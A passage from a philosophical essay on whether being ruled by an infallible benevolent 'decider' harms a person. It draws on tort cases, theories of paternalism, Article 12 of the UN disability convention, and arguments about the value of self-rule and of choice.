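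Lord Millett's reasoning is especially relevant because he found an injury to autonomy even though he thought society must regard the birth of a healthy child as, on balance, a benefit. But his view of the birth was a legal policy about how to value children, and Rees's daily life had changed enormously. The award could be rough compensation for years of unwanted work that the judges were unwilling to put a price on. Maclean, in *An Alexandrian approach to the knotty problem of wrongful pregnancy*, thinks the majority did not justify the award sufficiently.

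*Shaw v Kovac* (2017) concerned an 86-year-old man, Mr Ewan, whose doctors replaced his heart valve without properly explaining the risks. His aorta tore during the operation, and he died soon afterwards. The New Law Journal's *Damages* (2017) records that the claim was settled on the basis that he would have refused the operation if he had known the true risks. His daughter asked the Court of Appeal for a separate, additional award for the invasion of his right to decide.

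The court refused. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, Lord Justice Davis saw no principled way to calculate such an award and no need for one, because the hospital trust's admission of liability and the ordinary damages had already vindicated the estate. The law firm Weightmans, in *No damages for loss of personal autonomy*, adds that the ordinary award can be larger if a patient suffers more because she knows that someone has invaded her autonomy. This could not increase the award for Ewan, who never regained consciousness. The law compensates people for distress about a lost decision but gives nothing extra for the loss itself, which matches what a hedonist would say about Ann if she had never heard of her decider.

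In *ACB v Thomson Medical Pte Ltd and others* (2017), the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the idea of lost autonomy in more detail. A woman and her husband had used a fertility clinic to conceive a second child, and the clinic mistakenly fertilised her egg with a stranger's sperm. The couple noticed that their daughter's skin tone and hair colour differed from theirs, and blood tests revealed the error. The mother claimed the cost of raising the girl, but the trial judge rejected the claim because the mother had wanted a second child.

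The appeal court also refused the full cost of upbringing, partly because it thought the claim inconsistent with the relationship between parent and child. It then gave three reasons for thinking that lost autonomy was not an injury in its own right. Autonomy is a contested idea, and it is unclear that losing some of it makes a person worse off in the sense that negligence law requires. Recognising the loss would undermine the limits that courts have placed on negligence claims. It would also cover too many cases, since almost every wrong deprives its victim of some choice.

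The judges decided that the mother's real loss was "genetic affinity", her interest in having a child with her husband's genes as well as her own. PILA's *'Genetic affinity' found to be grounds for damages in negligence action* (2018) reports that they awarded 30% of the cost of raising the child, because no other standard was available for setting a sum. They compensated her for the particular thing over which she had lost control, not for losing control as such. Ann could not bring a similar claim if her decider protected every particular thing she cared about.

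In all four cases, something in the claimant's life changed besides who decided. *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust* comes closer to keeping the result fixed. The trust detained a psychiatric patient in hospital unlawfully, but it could have detained him lawfully and would have done so had it noticed the mistake. The trial judge held that the patient was falsely imprisoned but had suffered no loss, so he was entitled only to nominal damages, a token sum that acknowledges the breach of a right. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2015.

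In *Bostridge*, the court treated the case as a wrong without a loss, much as Kantians treat Ann's. But judges have practical reasons to prefer this treatment. They need rules that limit litigation and a way to calculate awards, and a lost decision is hard to price even if losing it is bad. Defendants may also find a fixed award convenient. In a later UK Supreme Court case about the earnings a child would lose by dying young, the defence argued mainly for paying nothing but, citing *Rees*, proposed a small conventional sum for "loss of choice" as a fallback. So the refusals are evidence about what courts can administer, and only weak evidence that people lose nothing when others decide for them.

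### A right without an interest

Critics object that a right is pointless if it protects no interest, because on Raz's own theory, a person has a right only if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for others to have a duty. If having the last word would not make Ann's life better in any way, it is hard to see why the decider should give up a chance to help her to respect her right to it.

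Gardner accepts that people are entitled to make foolish decisions about what is theirs. Someone can decide to get a giant squid tattooed across his whole face, or to leave his money in the care of a cousin addicted to gambling, and his decision still determines what others may do. But Gardner thinks this authority needs a justification, and he looks for one in the system as a whole. Giving owners wide control over their property may lead to less waste and cruelty than the alternatives, even though some owners choose badly.

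That defence is of little use to Ann, whose decider never chooses badly. Gardner also thinks acting freely has its own value, which can sometimes matter more than acting wisely. For property, he thinks this value counts about equally for and against the owner's right, because an owner's control limits everyone else's freedom. He says rights over one's own body need separate treatment. The balance may well be different there, since Ann's control over her own medical care takes little freedom from anyone else. But if acting freely is good for her, her right protects an interest after all.

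Kantians reply that the objection treats rights as tools for delivering benefits. In their view, rights determine who may decide, and that must be settled before anyone can act on an opinion about what is good for someone else. Ripstein writes that a person's decisions about her body and property determine what others may do with them, and are not evidence of an independent fact about what others ought to do. If authority over Ann belonged to whoever served her interests best, she would be her own master only as long as nobody else could serve them better. Kant rejects this when he denies that anyone may compel him to be happy according to that person's idea of welfare.

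This is a good reply to the charge that such a right makes no sense. A right can define people's standing toward one another, and the decider's skill does not show that Ann lacks that standing. But the reply gives no reason to think that Ann's life goes worse when someone violates the right. Suppose Ann has a sister who cares how her life goes. If the right protects no interest, the sister can be indignant at the decider on Ann's behalf, but she has no reason to feel sorry for Ann. Many people would expect the sister to feel both. If they still expect this after being reminded that the decider never makes a mistake, that is some evidence for the kind of interest Owens and Enoch describe.

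## Paternalism: whether being overruled for one's own good is an insult

Ann may feel insulted even if she can't name an interest that the decider has set back. People who object to being overruled for their own good often say they are being treated like children. If they are right, the insult might explain both why the decider wrongs Ann and why her sister would feel sorry for her.

### What counts as paternalism

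Paternalism is overriding or replacing a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. he does it without her consent; and
3. he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

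Suppose Ann accepts the night job that would damage her heart, and the decider cancels the contract to protect her health. This meets all three conditions. If the decider only urged her to turn the job down, it would be giving advice, which doesn't restrict her liberty. If she had asked it to cancel the contract, she would have consented. If it cancelled because she would be driving an ambulance half asleep, it would be protecting other people.

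The second condition is met whenever a person hasn't consented, even if they never refused. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) imagines that Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest would be very upset to find out, but the possibility has never occurred to him, so Sabina is not acting against any decision of his. Groll thinks she is still acting paternalistically. By the same reasoning, a decider that arranges Ann's life without her ever having heard of it is acting paternalistically too.

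The first condition is harder to apply. In an example from Fox's *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (2019), Angus is trying to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm doubts he can, so every morning Malcolm buys all the packets of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. Malcolm does not violate any of Angus's rights or liberties, but Fox thinks he is clearly being paternalistic. Cases like this have led some philosophers to define paternalism by its motive instead.

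Most people accept some interference when a person does not know what she is doing. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Soft paternalists would stop him only to make sure that he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knew. People who call paternalism insulting are mainly objecting to hard paternalism.

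### Shiffrin on distrust, Quong on status

In a 2000 article, Seana Shiffrin made the insult central to her account of paternalism. In her view, a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that concerns that person's interests or is legitimately under their control, because he thinks his is in some respect superior. Shiffrin thinks this shows a lack of respect for the person's capacity to judge or act, or for their authority over what is theirs.

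In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong defines a paternalist as someone who tries to improve another person's life because he doubts that she could manage it well herself, even with the relevant information. He may doubt her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. Quong borrows from John Rawls the idea that citizens have a capacity to plan, revise and rationally pursue their own conception of a good life. He argues that treating an adult as if she lacked this capacity, even temporarily, diminishes her moral status. A paternalist who trusts his own capacity but not hers also treats her as his inferior.

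Both versions support an argument about Ann:

1. The decider overrules Ann in a matter that is hers to settle.
2. It does so because it trusts its own judgement more than hers.
3. Overruling a competent adult for that reason treats her as less than an equal agent.
4. Treating her that way insults her.
5. So the decider insults Ann, even when overruling her does her good.

Shiffrin and Quong disagree about which acts are paternalistic. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes a case of Shiffrin's in which a park ranger stops someone from making a difficult climb because a fatal fall would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism, but Quong's definition excludes it because the ranger is not acting for the climber's good.

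Quong gives the example of refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that she will spend it on heroin. He thinks the refusal is paternalistic but that Shiffrin cannot call it so, because the lender controls the £50. Begon replies that the lender is trying to influence what the borrower does to her body, which is under the borrower's control. If this reply works, a decider that persuades a hospital not to offer Ann a job may insult her by settling her career out of distrust. The insult argument would then cover a case that the comparison with trespass does not cover.

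Quong and Shiffrin also differ about cases where someone lacks information. If the decider thinks only that Ann is unaware of her heart condition, it is not criticising her abilities, so Quong would find no insult. But it could simply tell her. If it overrules her instead, it may expect her to choose badly even when she knows, which both would consider insulting. Or it may think the choice need not be hers, which is an insult on Shiffrin's account but not obviously on Quong's.

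### When the distrust is justified

The decider judges better than Ann, and we can suppose they both know it. In a 2016 article, David Enoch argues that believing what the evidence supports about a person's abilities does not by itself wrong her. Whether she will choose badly is a question of fact, and she is not entitled to have others get it wrong to spare her feelings.

Fox reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a response to someone's excellence, such as Serena Williams's skill at tennis. Recognition respect is owed to everyone with a certain status, such as being a moral agent. Someone who denies that Williams is a great player is mistaken, but he has not withheld anything she is morally entitled to.

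This is a problem for the third premise, especially in Quong's version, because equal moral status does not require equal skill. An accountant can know that a client is hopeless with money without thinking the client matters less than other people. Peter de Marneffe adds that thinking someone is mistaken about what is best for him implies only that he is imperfectly rational, as everyone is. All human beings are poor judges compared with a decider that never errs, so its opinion of Ann does not even rank her below her neighbours.

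But a true judgement can still be insulting. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell gives the example of a stranger who tells an overweight passer-by that he is overweight. Cornell thinks paternalism is objectionable, whatever the paternalist's motive, because it implies that the paternalist knows better than the other person about something that is normally hers to control.

He does not think this is always insulting. If his wife occasionally makes him eat healthier food, she implies that he has a weakness, and he thinks it would be arrogant to object. He thinks paternalism becomes objectionable when it begins to imply "wholesale superiority". By that standard, Ann has a serious complaint, because her decider has power over her work, home, money and medical care.

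The example of the stranger is less useful for Ann's case. His remark is rude partly because it does no good and he has no business making it. The decider's actions do Ann good, and she learns nothing from them about her judgement that she has not already accepted. If they insult her, it must be because the decider acts on its opinion of her judgement, not because it holds or reveals that opinion.

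### Believing and acting

Enoch also thinks the fault lies in acting on the belief. The friend who wants a loan can ask what business it is of yours how she spends the money without denying that she will spend it badly. Her autonomy gives you what Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on some other reason, however strong that other reason is. In Raz's example, an exhausted banker has to decide on an investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment that evening, though it does not count for or against the investment itself.

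A comparison with an expert supports Enoch. Ann's cardiologist may know far more than she does about her heart, tell her bluntly that the night job is a mistake and try hard to change her mind. None of this insults Ann if the cardiologist accepts her refusal. The decider may have the same opinion for the same reasons, but it cancels the contract. Advice can also be insulting, as in Cornell's example of someone who tells everyone in a McDonald's queue about the nutritional content of their food. But those customers had not asked, whereas Ann went to the cardiologist for an opinion.

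Groll argues that we can disrespect a person's will even when we do what he wants because he wants it. Bob, a competent patient recovering from a stroke, refuses surgery to insert a feeding tube that he needs to survive. Suppose his doctor doesn't operate because she has calculated that the distress of forced surgery would make it worse for him overall. She has given his refusal great weight, but only as one consideration about his welfare. Groll thinks Bob could reasonably resent this, because a competent patient's refusal should make the calculation irrelevant.

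Groll's distinction helps with the variant in which Ann's decider only stands by. She wants the laboratory job. The decider concludes that the job is best for her, partly because she wants it, and lets her take it for that reason. A friend who let her take it because the decision is hers would bring about the same result. If Groll is right, the decider fails to respect her will even though it has not interfered.

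These views may exclude too much. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, adapts Richard Arneson's case of Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom is competent and knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks stopping him would be justified.

Jonathan Parry thinks people can forbid others to justify an action by appealing to the good it would do them. The lecture *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)* defends the same idea by comparing a person's control over her good to her control over her body and property. Van Oosterum objects that if Tom can rule out his own good as a justification, it is hard to see what could justify saving him. He also argues that Enoch and Groll cannot easily explain why paternalism is only *pro tanto* wrong, as they believe. He would instead weigh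 the reasons for and against each intervention. On that approach, the decider may be justified in overruling Ann when she has a lot to gain, although there is always some reason against it.

All of these views need an explanation of why the decision was Ann's. A pilot who refuses to let a passenger land the plane acts on a low opinion of her flying, but he does not insult her, because landing the plane was never up to her. The insult argument therefore depends on Ann having a right to decide. A reader who doubts that she has this right against someone with better judgment can reject the first premise, and will think that the decider, like the pilot, has not insulted anyone.

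### Insults that nobody hears about

According to Fox, who follows David Archard, someone can be insulted without taking offence. So the decider may have insulted Ann even though she does not know about the arrangement. If the insult lies in the decider's motive, it is there whether or not she finds out. If it lies in what the decider's actions express, it is less clear that Ann has been insulted, because it is odd to say that an action expresses something when nobody can interpret it.

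Even if someone can be insulted without knowing it, the insult may not harm her. Suppose an employer distrusts a clerk and secretly has a colleague check every letter she writes, but the colleague never finds anything to correct. The clerk would feel insulted if she found out, but it is not obvious that the checking made her life worse before then. Hedonists would say it did not, but on desire and objective-list theories, it could have. Dworkin makes a related point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, whether paternalism leaves her better off is partly a question about values, so evidence about her health or income cannot settle it.

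The insult argument does not show that respect is part of a person's good, so by itself it supports the claim that paternalism wrongs people, not that it harms them. The wrong may also be fairly mild. Fox thinks the insult of paternalism is not special, since a burglar also treats his victim as someone whose rights can be ignored. He thinks the paternalist's insult is less serious, because the paternalist acts for the person's sake and so acknowledges that she matters, while the burglar shows no concern for his victim. If Fox is right, a decider that cares only about Ann's good insults her about as little as anyone who overruled her could.

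### Article 12 and "best interests"

Many legal systems allow a guardian, doctor or judge to decide for an adult who lacks the mental capacity to make a decision, for example because of dementia, a learning disability or a severe mental illness. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires such decisions to be in the person's "best interests".

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people equal recognition before the law and requires measures relating to their legal capacity to respect their "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the article in *General comment no. 1 (2014), Article 12, Equal recognition before the law*. It rejected the best-interests standard for adults and called on states to replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else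 decides, with support that helps people make their own decisions. The committee said that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

Suppose a woman with dementia keeps falling at home but insists on staying there. A guardian applying a best-interests test might move her to a care home because she would be safer there. Under the committee's approach, her supporters would explain the danger, offer rails and a daily visitor, and accept her decision. If she could no longer communicate, they would try to work out what she would have wanted, given how she had lived.

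The committee's position resembles Enoch's, because it holds that even a real deficit in mental capacity does not justify taking away a person's legal capacity. Some of its objections would not apply to Ann's perfectly benevolent decider, who would not discriminate or misjudge a person's mind. These are that tests of mental capacity discriminate against disabled people and rest on the presumption that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed accurately. But the committee also says that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes, and that objection would apply however good the decider's judgement was.

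Psychiatrists have been among the strongest critics of the committee's approach. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that it could threaten disabled people's other rights, including their rights to health, liberty and life. A man who refuses medication during a psychotic episode may lose his home or his life because of a decision he would reject once he recovered. Respecting his refusal may do little for his self-rule if he needs treatment to regain the ability to run his life.

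The phrase "will and preferences" also poses a problem, because the two can conflict. A woman with severe anorexia may want to live but refuse all food. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" should mean a person's settled values and commitments, and that it should generally take priority over a conflicting momentary preference. But somebody else then has to decide which of the woman's wishes express her will. Legal critics make a similar point about the "best interpretation" standard, which improves the question being asked but still leaves the decision to another person.

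These critics have some basis in the text of Article 12, which requires measures to be proportional, to last for the shortest time possible and to be subject to regular independent review. Such limits make most sense for measures that restrict a person's choices, so some lawyers conclude that the treaty allows substituted decisions in exceptional cases. The committee's defenders can answer that supported decision-making also needs safeguards, because a supporter may pressure or manipulate the person being helped.

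The committee's interpretation carries authority but does not bind governments, and many still allow guardianship or compulsory treatment. The committee has kept its position, recommending in 2025 that North Korea abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making" (findings collected by the International Disability Alliance, 2025).

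## Self-rule as part of a good life

Ann may have a complaint based on her rank, her rights or the insult to her judgment, but none of these shows that her life goes worse. The most direct argument that it does is that running her own life is good for her in itself, as friendship and knowledge may be. If so, an arrangement that takes self-rule from her harms her in one respect, whether or not it also wrongs her.

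"Self-rule" can mean a capacity, a right or the exercise of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates basic autonomy, which requires only that a person be responsible and independent enough to speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which is an achievement. Ann can still reason and speak for herself under a decider. What she may lose is the achievement, which consists in actually directing her life by her own decisions. The argument about it runs as follows:

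1. Directing her own life is good for a person in itself, whether or not she values it.
2. A person whose decider makes her choices directs her own life less than she otherwise would.
3. Whatever deprives a person of something good in itself harms her in that respect.
4. So handing her choices to a decider harms her in one respect, however good its decisions are.

Most accounts of *pro tanto* harm include the third premise. The second is obvious when the decider acts but doubtful when it only stands by. Most of the dispute is about the first. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes a version of the first premise and works out what follows from it. In his version, self-rule is one good among several. It is also "adverbial", meaning that people achieve it through the way they pursue other things, such as a career or a marriage, and seldom by aiming at it. Finally, it is a pattern over a whole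 life or a large part of one, so a single free decision to hand everything over is not enough for self-rule.

### Mill on individuality and on the good despot

John Stuart Mill seems to state the first premise outright in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. He writes that a person with reasonable common sense and experience does best to lay out his life in his own way, "because it is his own mode" and not because it is the best in itself. But he goes on to compare a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fit a man only if they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. That is an argument about fit, so it doesn't count against Ann's decider, who knows exactly what suits her.

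Another passage in the chapter supports the premise better. Mill says that someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, reason, foresee, discriminate between options and hold to his decision, while someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the ape-like ability to imitate. Mill allows that such a person might be guided "in some good path" and kept out of harm's way, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. Mill assumes good results here, as Ann's story does, and still thinks something is missing.

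But worth as a human being may not be the same as well-being. Wall notes that an ideal of personal excellence can make a life better without making it better for the person who lives it. A violinist who ruins her health for her art may have a more impressive life but a less fortunate one. Mill would probably have denied that excellence and well-being differ here, since he says that people who develop their individuality become more valuable to themselves and live more fully. Anyone who distinguishes the two can agree with Mill about excellence and still deny that Ann is harmed.

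Mill's discussion of the good despot is a different argument, though people easily confuse the two. In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill grants for the sake of argument that an absolute ruler could be virtuous and all-seeing. He argues that the subjects' intelligence would still decline, because few people think hard about a question when their thinking will have no practical effect. Their sympathies would narrow too, because someone with nothing to do for his country stops caring about it. In a country at all advanced, he considers a good despotism worse than a bad one because it saps people's energy more. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

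These are claims about effects, and an instrumentalist can accept all of them. The strict version of Ann's story assumes that her judgment stays sharp, perhaps because her decider gives her difficult problems whose answers change nothing in her life. If she would still lack something, it is the power to settle anything by her own thinking, and only the argument of *On Liberty* can explain why that would matter.

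### Responsibility for more, and the societies that require choice

In a passage from *Perfectionism* (1993) that Wall quotes, Thomas Hurka says that someone who chooses both realises one option and blocks the others. Suppose ten posts are open to Ann and she takes the one in the hospital laboratory. It is then her doing both that she works there and that she is not a teacher, a surveyor or any of the other seven things she might have been. If the decider assigns her the laboratory post, she may do the work equally well, but the decider has ruled out the other nine posts. Hurka thinks she is then less widely active and less effective.

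His account has the advantage of explaining what is good about choosing. It also implies that this good grows with the number of options, which is hard to believe without some limit. If Ann had a hundred posts open to her, she would be responsible for rejecting ninety-nine, but hardly better off for it. Wall thinks that the variety and quality of options matter as well as their number, and that beyond some point further autonomy may bring no benefit. Hurka's theory is also about human excellence, so the gap between excellence and well-being is as much a problem for him as for Mill.

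Joseph Raz ties autonomy to well-being more closely. As Colburn notes, Raz describes it as an ideal of self-creation, in which a person is part author of her own life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that where a society builds its main institutions around individual choice, people can prosper only by being autonomous. He does not claim that every good life in history has been autonomous. An arranged marriage can be good where everybody marries that way. But suppose Ann lives in a society where marrying means that two people chose each other. If her decider picks her husband, she doesn't have quite what her neighbours have, even if he is the man she would have picked.

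This explains how self-rule could be good for Ann whatever she thinks of it, without condemning the lives of people in other times and places. But it gives the first premise only limited support. If autonomy matters because of how Ann's society organises marriage and work, its value would shrink once everyone there had a decider and the institutions adapted. Wall mentions the Old Order Amish, whose community does not support autonomy but gives its members many ways to use their bodies, affections and imaginations. Someone who thinks some of the Amish live very well can still say that their lives lack one good thing, but not that nobody lives well without autonomy.

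### Choosing a present

T. M. Scanlon starts from particular choices instead of whole lives. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he published in 1988, he distinguishes three reasons why a person may want an outcome to depend on what she chooses. He gives the example of choosing an anniversary present for his wife.

The first reason to choose for oneself is instrumental. People who order their own meal in a restaurant usually get one they like. When Ann picks a present for her husband, this reason already counts against her making the choice, since he would choose better himself. It counts even more heavily in favour of leaving the choice to a decider that knows exactly what would please him.

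Scanlon called the second kind of value "demonstrative" and later, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), "representational". He wants to choose his wife's present himself because it will then reflect his feelings, his memory of what she likes and the trouble he took. Ann's decider could buy the same book she would have bought, but the book would not show that she remembered a remark her husband made in March. Scanlon also wants to furnish his apartment and write his lectures himself, even if a decorator or a talented student would do it better. He feels this more strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

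The third kind of value is symbolic. Where adults normally choose presents for their spouses, an adult who isn't allowed to seems less competent than adults are expected to be. Scanlon compares this to the position of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. This value depends on what people expect of one another, so it would largely disappear if everyone in Ann's town had a decider. *The concise argument*, an editorial about choice in healthcare, reports Tom Walker's view that being offered a choice has symbolic value whether or not the patient takes it up. If he is right, a decider that asked Ann whether she would like to choose the present, and chose it only when she declined, would preserve that value.

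Only representational value accounts for a loss to Ann beyond a worse result or a slight on her competence. The present means more because she chose it, and choosing it is part of what makes it a gift from her. Self-rule here is part of another good, her marriage, rather than a separate good. The example gives no reason to think that Ann loses anything when the decider picks her antibiotic. Representational value can also be negative. Scanlon mentions Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have looked like a judgment about which child she loved more.

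### A controller who never needs to step in

In the other version of the story, Ann makes the choices, but the decider could overrule her. Harry Frankfurt described a similar arrangement in a 1969 paper about moral responsibility. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will make him decide differently if necessary. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible for his action as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence had nothing to do with why Jones acted.

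If self-rule means being the author of one's actions, Frankfurt's reasoning implies that Ann loses none of it as long as her decider does not intervene, because the decider had nothing to do with why she took the laboratory post.

The matter is less clear on Hurka's account, because the extra responsibility Ann gains is for what she does *not* do. Suppose she turns down the night job that would damage her heart, and the decider would have stopped her from taking it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who decides not to rescue a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. He is to blame for not trying, but many people hesitate to call him responsible for failing to save her. Ann may likewise be responsible for deciding against the night job, but not for the fact that she doesn't end up working it.

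Wall takes the firmer position that a person's autonomy depends partly on what she could have done had she decided differently. He imagines someone who deliberates over several options, picks the one she thinks best, and then learns that it was the only one she had. He expects her to judge that her choice lacked something significant. On this view, a decider that would block Ann's worse choices takes something from her even if she never makes one.

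By Wall's test, however, Ann loses nothing if the decider would let her do anything she chose while keeping the power to stop her. If she had chosen the night job, she would have got it. Mill considered a despot of this kind, who holds his power in reserve and lets the people govern themselves. He objected that they could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance". But Ann has never heard of the decider, so this cannot trouble her. Anyone who thinks the decider still makes her life worse has to rely on the claim that domination is bad, because she is running her own life in any ordinary sense.

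### Whether the decider would give the choices back

If self-rule is part of what is good for Ann, a perfectly benevolent decider that could give up its power would return each choice to her unless it could improve the results by more than self-rule was worth to her. How much of her life it would still run depends on the choices. For each choice, let *g* be the improvement in results if the decider makes it, and let *s* now stand for the value to Ann of making it herself. The numbers below are invented.

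| Choice | *g* | *s* | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present for her husband | 1 | 6 | Ann |
| Which of two equally good flats to rent | 0 | 2 | Ann |
| What career to follow | 5 | 9 | Ann |
| Which antibiotic to take | 4 | 1 | The decider |
| Whether to stop her heart tablets | 40 | 8 | The decider |

A decider that kept all five choices would improve Ann's results by 50 and reduce her self-rule by 26, for a net gain of 24. If it gave back the first three, it would improve her results by 44 and reduce her self-rule by 9, for a net gain of 35. Taking over her whole life would therefore be a mistake about what is good for her, which a perfectly benevolent decider would not make.

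The argument is strongest when no option is best. Wall borrows Robert Nozick's idea that valuable things often have no single correct ranking, so a person expresses her individuality in how she combines them. A quiet life in the valley and a busy one in the city may be good in ways that nobody can measure against each other. In such a case, even an infallible decider has no better answer than Ann's, and if *s* is above zero, it has a reason to let her choose.

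Ann's original story needs a qualification, because it allowed a decider to run her entire life while only matching the choices she would have made. If self-rule is good for her, such a decider either cannot give up its power or is not perfectly benevolent. To use the story as a test without assuming the answer, we have to suppose that the decider is infallible about her job, health, home and money, and leave open whether it is right to keep deciding. The argument cannot show that *s* is above zero, because if hedonism is true and Ann does not mind being ruled, the same decider would see no reason to hand anything back.

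Mill made a related argument. He thought the best excuse for a despot would be that he really educated his people, who would then demand control of their own affairs. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, show how seriously Mill took the idea of an enlightened ruler who cultivates the virtues that democracy needs. Such a ruler gives up power because his subjects have learned to govern, whereas Ann's decider would give her choices back even if she never got better at making them.

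The argument removes the fear that perfect benevolence would lead to total control, but the *pro tanto* harm remains. In the table she still loses 9 units of self-rule. Raz, however, thinks autonomy has value only in the pursuit of something good. On his view, if stopping her tablets would be a worthless choice, making it herself would have no value for her, and her loss would fall from 9 to 1.

The decider also sets the terms on which Ann gets choices back. It returns the ones it cannot much improve and keeps the ones she would get badly wrong, so she rules herself only as far as she is good enough at it. The decider could avoid the trade-off by returning a choice and arranging the circumstances so that she chooses well. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, describes a cafeteria owner who places the bacon away from eye level to help a customer keep kosher. The customer may still take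 it, so the final choice is his, and leaving it fits his deepest commitments. But his lunch fits them largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. Full autonomy, in his view, requires that a person's life fit her commitments *because* she was in control of it. On that view, a decider that steered Ann toward good choices would give her back less autonomy than it seemed to.

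### Losses that nobody feels

Hedonists reject the first premise, and so does anyone who accepts an experience requirement, the principle that nothing affects how well a person's life goes unless it affects her experience. On either view, a decider that Ann never notices does not harm her.

Nozick's experience machine is the usual reply. It would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank, and many people say they would refuse to enter it. If they are right to refuse, the experience requirement is false. But they may be refusing because they want real friends and real achievements, and Ann has both. The example can therefore help answer an objection to the first premise, but it doesn't support the premise itself. A hedonist can also argue that people are attracted to self-rule, and prefer Sen's market to his dictator, because they have long experience of bad deciders.

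### People who would rather not decide

Other critics accept that people can lose something good without feeling the loss, but think that self-rule is good only for people who want it. Some people find decisions a burden and would gladly let someone else make them. It seems presumptuous to tell them that they are missing part of a good life.

Wall replies that people can benefit from autonomy without valuing it, though valuing it may add to the benefit. Few people set out to be autonomous, yet many look back with satisfaction on having lived in their own way. People think similarly about other goods on an objective list. A man who has never wanted friends, for example, may be worse off for having none. The comparison is weaker for someone who has thought carefully about self-rule and prefers to do without it, because she reached that preference by using the judgment that Wall prizes.

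Defenders can also point out that many people refuse to delegate important choices even to someone they believe would choose better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* uses the example of a patient considering a complicated operation, and notes that this evidence is hard to interpret. If making the decision always adds to the patient's well-being, nobody else could choose better for him overall. If it doesn't, his refusal suggests that he cares about deciding for some reason other than his own good. The evidence supports the claim that delegating harms him only on the first interpretation.

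### How much it is worth

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice has no value of its own, however useful it may be. He thinks certain conditions would hold if it did, and he argues that they cannot all hold together.

- A reasonable person could prefer either buying or going without, so having both options is better than having only one: *v*(buy, skip) > *v*(buy).
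- Adding an option never reduces the value: *v*(free, buy, skip) ≥ *v*(buy, skip).
- Adding options that any rational person would rank below one already available does not increase it: *v*(free) ≥ *v*(free, buy, skip).
- Someone with one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is: *v*(buy) = *v*(free).

Together these conditions imply that *v*(free) is both greater than *v*(buy) and equal to it. So if "at least as good as" is transitive, as Gustafsson assumes, at least one of the conditions is false. He concludes that freedom of choice is not intrinsically valuable.

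A defender of self-rule can reply in at least two ways. Hurka's account suggests rejecting the third condition, because someone who turns down a bad option has still done something. The defender can also reject the second condition, because free insurance leaves the person nothing to think about, so she has more options but less need to use her judgment. This second reply is open only to someone who values the exercise of judgment and not the range of options as such, but that is already the first premise about Ann.

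Even if self-rule has some value, it need not have much. Lowe, in *The deep error of political libertarianism*, argues that the libertarian view of self-ownership implies a dubious claim about how much choice matters compared with other valuable capacities. Someone who loses her memory or her ability to love has surely lost more than someone who can no longer choose her bank. Some choices also matter much more than others. Scanlon observes that some people resent even a brief buzzer reminding them to fasten their seat belts, but he thinks the loss is trivial and the constrained choice is better to have. Most people would put choosing a career or a spouse far above choosing a bank or whether to wear a seat belt. A theory that gave every choice the same weight would give too much weight to the antibiotic in Ann's case and too little to the marriage.

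## What a decision right is worth apart from its results: measures and experiments

People who think self-rule is good in itself seldom say how good it is. Economists have tried to measure this by what people will give up for it. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice, and a control premium is what a person gives up in expected results to keep that right. If people give up expected results even when choosing for themselves cannot improve them, they must care about something besides results.

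### A menu worth its best option

Economists usually value a set of options, or menu, by the best thing on it. If *u*(x) is the value of option x to the person choosing, the value of menu A is:

V(A) = the highest *u*(x) of any option x in A.

Suppose Ann can rent one of three flats, which are worth 5, 8 and 3 to her. The menu is worth 8, the value of its best flat. If the decider removes the first and third flats, the menu is still worth 8, and if it signs the lease on the second flat without asking her, she still gets 8. By this measure, she loses nothing if the decider always picks the best option.

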